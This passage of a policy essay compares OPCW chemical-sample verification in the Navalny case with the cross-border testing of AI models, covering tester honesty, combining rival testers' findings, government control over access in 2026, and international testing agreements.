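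Germany asked the OPCW to take its own samples. On September 6, an OPCW team watched hospital staff draw blood and collect urine, and two designated laboratories analysed the samples. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) says the laboratories found signs of a cholinesterase inhibitor, a chemical that blocks an enzyme the nervous system needs. It was structurally similar to Novichoks that member states had added to the treaty's lists in 2019, but was not itself listed.

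Russia said its own tests in Omsk and Moscow had found no nerve agent. Analysing what remained of the Omsk samples was an obvious way to investigate the contradiction. Russia proposed that its experts and the OPCW's do this together at a St Petersburg laboratory that it described as OPCW-certified, using equipment and reagents brought by the OPCW. The OPCW declined in letters that both sides agreed to publish (OPCW, 2020). It said it had never done a joint analysis on such a visit and that sending samples to designated laboratories guaranteed independence. It offered to send the Omsk samples to those laboratories, but required Navalny's consent and an agreement on legal protection for its staff.

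The two sides never resolved this. In February 2021, the Russian Federation (2021) complained that the OPCW wanted the samples without Russian participation, even though the OPCW's handling of alleged chemical attacks in Syria had shaken trust in the organization. Russia also distrusted the laboratories that had already done the work. According to Sputnik (2020), its foreign ministry said the two unnamed laboratories were apparently linked to Western military and political structures.

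Each side's main objection was about impartiality rather than the competence of the other's chemists, so better proficiency-test scores would not have resolved it. The OPCW did not question the St Petersburg laboratory's skill in its letters, but it would not let the state under suspicion help analyse the evidence. Russia suspected that the OPCW's laboratories served Russia's opponents.

Outsiders had less information than in the Salisbury case. Germany published the summary but would not let the OPCW give Russia the full report. Russia complained that the German documents described no method of analysis and did not give the chemical's formula. It said Germany did not want Russia to learn how German military chemists identify Novichoks. Sweden told Russia to ask Germany about the formula because Sweden had acted at Germany's request, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden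 reply to Russia’s questions about Navalny’s poisoning* (2021).

There was a reasonable case for keeping the formula of an unlisted nerve agent secret, because it could help someone make the agent. AI testers would have the same problem with a transcript in which a model explains how to make a virus more dangerous. A government may therefore be least willing to publish the best evidence for an uplift finding.

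### Competence and honesty

A good grade shows that a tester can find the truth, but not that the tester, or the government it answers to, will report it. An honest answer earns a better grade in a proficiency test, but in a real case it may embarrass an ally or cost a domestic company billions of dollars.

Suppose an American tester misses 10% of dangerous models in proficiency tests, where it doesn't know who made each model, and its government suppresses 20% of its warnings about American models. The tester finds 90% of the dangerous American models but reports only 72% of them (0.9 × 0.8), leaving 28% unreported. Its published miss rate would still be 10%.

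One remedy is to give the same model to testers from opposed states. Imagine a Chinese tester that also misses 10% of dangerous models and has no reason to protect American ones, but invents warnings about 20% of harmless American models. If the testers' errors are independent and the American tester raises no false alarms, the results for American models depend heavily on how a government combines their findings:

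| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the American tester | 28% | 0% |
| Rely on the Chinese tester | 10% | 20% |
| Restrict if either gives a warning | 3% | 20% |
| Restrict only if both give a warning | 35% | 0% |

The last rule lets each state protect its own companies with a veto. The third rule catches nearly all the dangerous models but lets a rival keep harmless ones off the market. A government could improve the third rule by asking for evidence whenever only one tester gives a warning. A third tester, from neither country, would then repeat the decisive part of the test. If the third tester reliably rejected invented warnings and confirmed real ones, the government would miss only 3% of dangerous models and restrict no harmless ones.

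Checking a finding by repeating the test works best for warnings about cyber attacks, since uplift trials take months to repeat. It does little to expose invented findings of no uplift, which are harder to check.

The OPCW could use opposed laboratories in the same way, and may sometimes do so without the public knowing. But if it doesn't name them, a sceptical government can assume that they were all on the other side. An AI scheme could name the testers when it publishes a finding. They could then defend their work, which Spiez could not, but governments and companies would know whom to pressure next time. Keeping the names secret until publication would at least protect the testers while they work.

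Another remedy is to publish the data behind a finding. For a cyber test, the tester could publish the prompts, settings, scores and most of the logs, leaving out working attacks on unpatched software. For a biological test, it could publish the study design and statistics and let cleared experts from several countries read the dangerous transcripts in a secure room. It could also publish cryptographic hashes of the complete files on the day of the finding, so that others could detect any later change. Publishing data makes it harder to invent a result, but a tester can still hide one by publishing nothing. Requiring testers to register every test before starting would make a missing result visible.

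An examiner might already use disguised reference models to check a tester's skill. These models could also partly test honesty, because the examiner would see whether the tester's warning reached other governments. A tester that failed would lose much of its credibility, but passing would not prove that the tester's government would be equally open about a model that mattered more to the economy or the armed forces.

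### Who gets to test a new model

A qualified tester can do little without access to the models. A round robin on a new closed model needs the developer's consent, and in 2026 the developer's government also became involved.

In September 2026, the US government asked American developers to hold new models back from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The Trump administration reversed this request in October, again allowing developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to give UK AISI early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters' request for comment.

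The request was a sharp change from the year before, when NIST (2025) described how CAISI, in partnership with UK AISI, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in the companies' systems. UK AISI's access had since come to depend on American policy, even though the institute had not become less competent.

That policy increasingly treats advanced models as matters of national security. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, a 2026 executive order provided for a voluntary preview of certain models by the US government before any other "trusted partner" sees them. The threshold for coverage is classified. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing CNBC, reports that the administration also temporarily blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and began deciding which organisations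 could use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said companies take part voluntarily.

The American tests are hard for other governments to evaluate. In August, the White House completed a framework for cybersecurity testing under which developers may give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days (Channel Insider, *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests*, 2026). The administration does not plan to publish the framework, and only a select group of companies will know the details (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). A foreign government that received an American finding could therefore be unable to tell what the tester had measured, even if it knew the tester's grade on the proficiency test.

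A 30-day first look could also spoil a round robin. If the British testers had to wait for the Americans to finish, and the company wanted to release the model soon afterwards, the British might have only a few days to test it. Any difference between the two findings might then reflect the time each team had. The testers would need access to the same version over the same period, which a company can arrange only if its government allows it.

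The October reversal restored British access, but the American government can change its mind again. A proficiency test could avoid this problem by using models that the examiner owns. Grading could then continue, but a grade is of little use to other governments if the tester can't get access to the next important model.

### What governments have promised each other

Two agreements from late 2026 mention cooperation on testing, but neither commits a government to accept another's findings.

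Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security on October 13. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on what advanced models can do and how to evaluate them. The two countries will also share more information, sending sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They will only be "exploring" coordinated evaluations. The announcement's one use of the word "recognition" refers to security practices that follow compatible standards, not to test results.

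The Canadian officials in the opening example therefore have a good way to learn about the British virus result and discuss it with the people who produced it. They have no announced duty to act on it, but private access to the data might persuade them more than a treaty obligation would.

The Paris Declaration, signed on November 9, has more signatories, and its text goes further. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google, Meta and Z.ai did not sign.

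The signatories committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with shared standards and tools. The framework would focus particularly on misuse, including for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. Both would make testers easier to compare, although the most important evidence about weapons uplift may be too sensitive to publish.

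The declaration also says that developers will support testing by "qualified independent evaluators", where appropriate and in line with existing arrangements. It does not define "qualified", and a proficiency test could supply a definition. The reference to existing arrangements may also allow a government to ask a company to wait, as the American government did in September. The signatories do not commit to testing the same model together or to accepting each other's results.

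The United States and China have agreed to hold a bilateral dialogue on AI, but it does not appear to have produced any public commitment to shared testing or to accepting each other's findings.

### Could rivals take part?

The best argument that governments could accept the findings is the OPCW's proficiency testing, in which Russian, Chinese, Iranian and American laboratories all got A's in the same recent test. Russian laboratories stayed in the programme despite the disputes over the Salisbury and Navalny poisonings. A government can apparently reject the OPCW's conclusions in a particular case and still want the OPCW to designate its own laboratories.

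China would have a practical reason to join an AI scheme. Its companies want foreign customers, and a Chinese tester with a strong public record could reassure governments that don't trust an American assessment of a Chinese model. The United States would benefit in the same way in countries that suspect CAISI of favouring American companies. If the examiner supplied the models, neither country would have to show its own models to the other.

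But the OPCW's members have all renounced chemical weapons, and a soil sample containing a nerve agent is not a valuable national possession. The AI models that most need testing are commercial products, and their home governments may also see them as strategic assets. Letting a rival test one before release could reveal what it can do, where its safeguards fail and perhaps how to copy some of its abilities. Chemists have kept secrets too. Germany kept its methods secret in the Navalny case, but the OPCW could still take its own samples from him. A foreign tester has no comparable way to sample a closed model that a company won't share.

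Elicitation skills are also useful for more than safety, so a team that gets higher scores than others from the same model might not want to show a rival how. The examiner could limit what rivals learn by grading results and keeping the methods confidential, although it would have to read enough of the logs to detect cheating.

Rival governments might put their laboratories through the same proficiency tests but refuse to open their unreleased models to each other. For open-weight models, passing the tests could be enough for both to publish findings that other governments would take seriously. For closed models, a rival would usually have to wait for the public release and test the product with its safeguards on. It could still find dangerous abilities that way, but could not credibly say that the underlying model gives no uplift.
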